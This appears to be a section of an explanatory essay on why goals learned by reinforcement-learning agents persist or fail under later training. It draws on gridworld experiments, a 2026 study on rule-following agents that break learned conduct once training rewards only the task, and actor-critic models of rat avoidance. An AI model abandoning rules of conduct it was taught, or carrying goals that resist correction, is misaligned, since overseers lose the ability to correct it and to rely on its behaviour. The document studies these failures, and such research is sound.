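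In GoalCycle3D, the adversary would need control over the partner. The guarantee is also weaker there, because the agent can't see the correct order of the spheres. Even an excellent agent has to risk some penalties when its partner is unhelpful, so its regret can't be 0 everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a modified guarantee for such cases, which allows for the regret that no policy could avoid.

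### Learning a new goal on top of an old one

Training an agent on something else may not replace a wrong preference it has already learned. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents kept preferences from their first round of training after a second round with a different object, even though each round lasted 3 million steps.

If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable than it would have been after the second stage alone, and the new feature gained less value.

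Brown and Young's model, in which an object's value is the sum of the weights for its colour and shape, explains these results. Training raises the weights of the current goal until its value reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4, all weights start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. The model then gives these results:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring | Value of the red cross | Value of the latest goal |
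|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Training on a black ring changes only the weights for black and ring, so the agent still values the red cross as much as before. A red ring starts training with a value of 2 because the agent already values red, and training splits the missing 2 points between red and ring. In this simplified version, the agent ends up preferring the red cross to the red ring, although it was trained most recently on the red ring.

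The full model also lets training on one feature affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the first stage fitted the data less well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so most of the variation depended on what an agent had trained on and relatively little on the order of training.

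Some of the agents trained with a distractor, a second object that earned nothing. For these agents, the model's formula rewards choosing the goal over the distractor, so training lowers the weights of features that only the distractor has. This suggests that an old goal is more likely to lose its value if it is in the maze alongside the new one during training.

Extra training on apples in grids without shields would therefore make the shield agent better at reaching apples, but might not weaken its tendency to seek shields. To weaken that tendency, the agent would need to train in grids with both shields and apples but no monsters, where each trip to a shield delays reaching an apple.

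The equation that Soubki and colleagues derived for traits in training leads to a similar conclusion. If every output shows a behaviour, or none does, training cannot select for or against it, so the behaviour stays as it is. In their simulation, a property could not spread if none of the possible answers had it, however strong its intended correlation with success.

### When later training rewards only the task

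In the maze experiments, the old goal did not affect reward in the second stage. Later training can also reward the opposite of what an agent learned first. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. It tests whether conduct learned from human judgements survives training that rewards only the task.

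The experiment used a formula instead of human judges to determine how often each choice would be rewarded in 144 situations, which differed in how much the task and the rule mattered. In 60 of these situations, completing the task was never rewarded, so doing it was a violation.

The agents first trained for 20,000 rounds with these judges, meeting each situation about 139 times. They then trained for 3,000 rounds in a sandbox that always rewarded the task, meeting each situation about 21 more times. The researchers compared a simple learner that counts past rewards with two kinds of small neural network. Prediction networks learned how often the judges rewarded each choice and acted in the same proportions. Reward-seeking networks learned to repeat their own rewarded actions.

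Some networks learned only from the newest round. Others used replay, meaning they also trained on rounds drawn from their whole history.

| Learner | Violations after the switch to the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Counts all past rewards | 13% after 21 encounters with each situation |
| Prediction network with full replay | 12% after 21 encounters |
| Prediction network without replay | More than 97% after 3.5 encounters |
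| Reward-seeking network with full replay | None |
| Reward-seeking network without replay | 100% after 10 encounters |

All figures are averages over five random seeds. For both kinds of network, a few encounters in the sandbox outweighed everything the network had learned from the judges unless training included replay.

The counting learner shows why a long history helps. It starts as if it had seen one reward for each choice. If the judges have rewarded conduct $n_H$ times in a situation and the sandbox has then rewarded the task $n$ times, the learner completes the task with probability

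$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

With $n_H = 139$ and $n = 21$, the probability is 22/162, or about 0.14. It reaches one half only when $n$ equals $n_H$, so reversing the behaviour takes as many sandbox rewards as it took human rewards to establish it.

The first violation comes much sooner. If someone checks one decision at each encounter in the sandbox, a violation is more likely than not within 12 encounters after 100 rewards for good conduct, and within 37 after 1,000. Ten times as much experience makes the delay only about three times as long, because the delay grows with the square root of $n_H$.

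The reward-seeking network with replay never broke the rule, probably because its history still contained far more rewards for conduct than for the task in those situations. But it had not learned a firm rule. When Brennan and colleagues tested it before the sandbox with tasks twice as valuable as any in its training, it broke the rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the prediction network with replay.

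Replay also preserves bad habits. In a second experiment, the agents spent 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and then 20,000 with the judges. At the end, the counting learner and the prediction network with replay still violated the rule about 10% of the time. The violation rate of the prediction network without replay fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. An agent that forgets its early experience is therefore easier to correct, but it also loses good behaviour more easily.

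The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but they propose an experiment to find out. The simulated judges were always consistent about the 60 forbidden situations, and real people might not be.

The effect of replay on the gridworld agents would depend on whether the old and new situations look different. The shield agent can see when a grid has no monsters, so replaying old episodes could keep it collecting shields among monsters while it learned to ignore shields on grids without them. The partner agent can't tell an anti-expert from an expert until the first penalty. Replaying episodes with reliable experts would reinforce following the partner, which could make the agent slower to correct.

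### Avoidance that prevents its own correction

Some behaviours can last after the situation has changed in the agent's favour, even if the agent keeps learning. For example, an agent that always avoids a danger never finds out that the danger has gone.

Psychologists have studied this problem in animals. *Safety out of control* describes a typical experiment, in which a tone warns a rat of an electric shock that it can prevent by pressing a lever or moving to another place. Rats learn to do this, which puzzled early theorists because the only result is that nothing happens, and nothing happens most of the time anyway. The review *Avoidance learning* recounts that researchers at first treated such responses as reflexes, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Unlike salivating, which does not stop the food from arriving, the rat's response prevents the shock, so a rat that responds every time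 gets no further evidence about whether the shock would still come if it did not respond.

Animals often keep responding to avoid a shock when two-factor theory predicts that they should stop. According to the theory, a rat first learns to fear a tone that signals shock, then learns to press a lever because pressing brings relief. Once pressing reliably prevents the shocks, the tone is no longer followed by them, so the fear should fade and the rat should stop pressing.

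Actor-critic models can explain this. They combine a critic, like the one in DeepMind's gridworld agents, with an actor that learns which response to choose. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that such models include aspects of the two-factor theory. The critic's prediction plays much the same role as fear, but the actor's preference can remain after the prediction changes.

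A calculation shows how. In *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning*, a model of rats, a shock counts as −4 or −8 depending on the rat's sex, and pressing the lever costs 0.2 for the effort. Both actor and critic learn from a prediction error, which has the same formula as the credit for picking up a shield: the immediate reward plus the critic's discounted new prediction, minus its previous one. Consider a simplified version with one decision per tone, a shock of −4 and a value of 0 for whatever comes afterwards:

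| Stage | Critic's value for the tone | Response | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat expects a shock | −4 | Presses | −0.2 + 4 = 3.8 |
| Pressing has become reliable | −0.2 | Presses | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
| The shocks have stopped | −0.2 | Presses | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
| The shocks have stopped | −0.2 | Does not press | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

At first, pressing turns out much better than the critic predicts, so the actor develops a strong preference for it. Later the critic predicts only the small penalty for pressing, and the prediction error falls to 0. The "fear" has almost gone by then, but the actor's preference stays because an error of 0 doesn't change it. When the experimenter switches off the shocks, a rat that presses experiences exactly what it did before.

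The rat can learn about the change only by failing to press. If it presses 99% of the time, this happens about once in 100 tones, and it learns little each time because not pressing avoids a penalty of only 0.2. If pressing carried no penalty, both errors in the last two rows would be 0, and the model would never unlearn the response.

Agents that train alone in Goal Cycle can learn to stop after the first tile. If the designers then removed the penalty for wrong tiles, an agent that always stopped there could not discover the change. Training without a penalty from the start worked because those agents had not learned to avoid the tiles.

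An adversary that searches for regret could in principle detect that an agent is avoiding a harmless place, since the agent is missing rewards. But it may fail to do so if it estimates regret from the agent's own best result. An agent that has never entered the place has never recorded a better return, so its estimated regret is 0. For the same reason, the adversary in Keys and Chests could not detect the chests that the agent had never opened. Detecting the problem requires calculating what the agent could have earned or making it try the alternative.

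The shield agent isn't caught in this way. It could keep hoarding in the test because its weights were fixed, but if learning resumed, it would soon get evidence against hoarding. Apples still earn points on an empty grid, and even the 25-step agents collect some. Suppose the agent goes for an apple half the time and a shield the other half, so that it expects 0.5 points per trip. An apple then brings 0.5 points more than expected, and a shield 0.5 less. Both results push the agent towards apples without requiring it to take any risk.

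Even if monsters were invisible, and the agent had to infer from the absence of attacks that they were gone, it would collect apples on the way and could discover that shields no longer helped. An agent that hid in a corner whenever there might be monsters would be a closer match to the rat. It would collect no apples there, and the corner would look equally safe whether or not any monsters were left.
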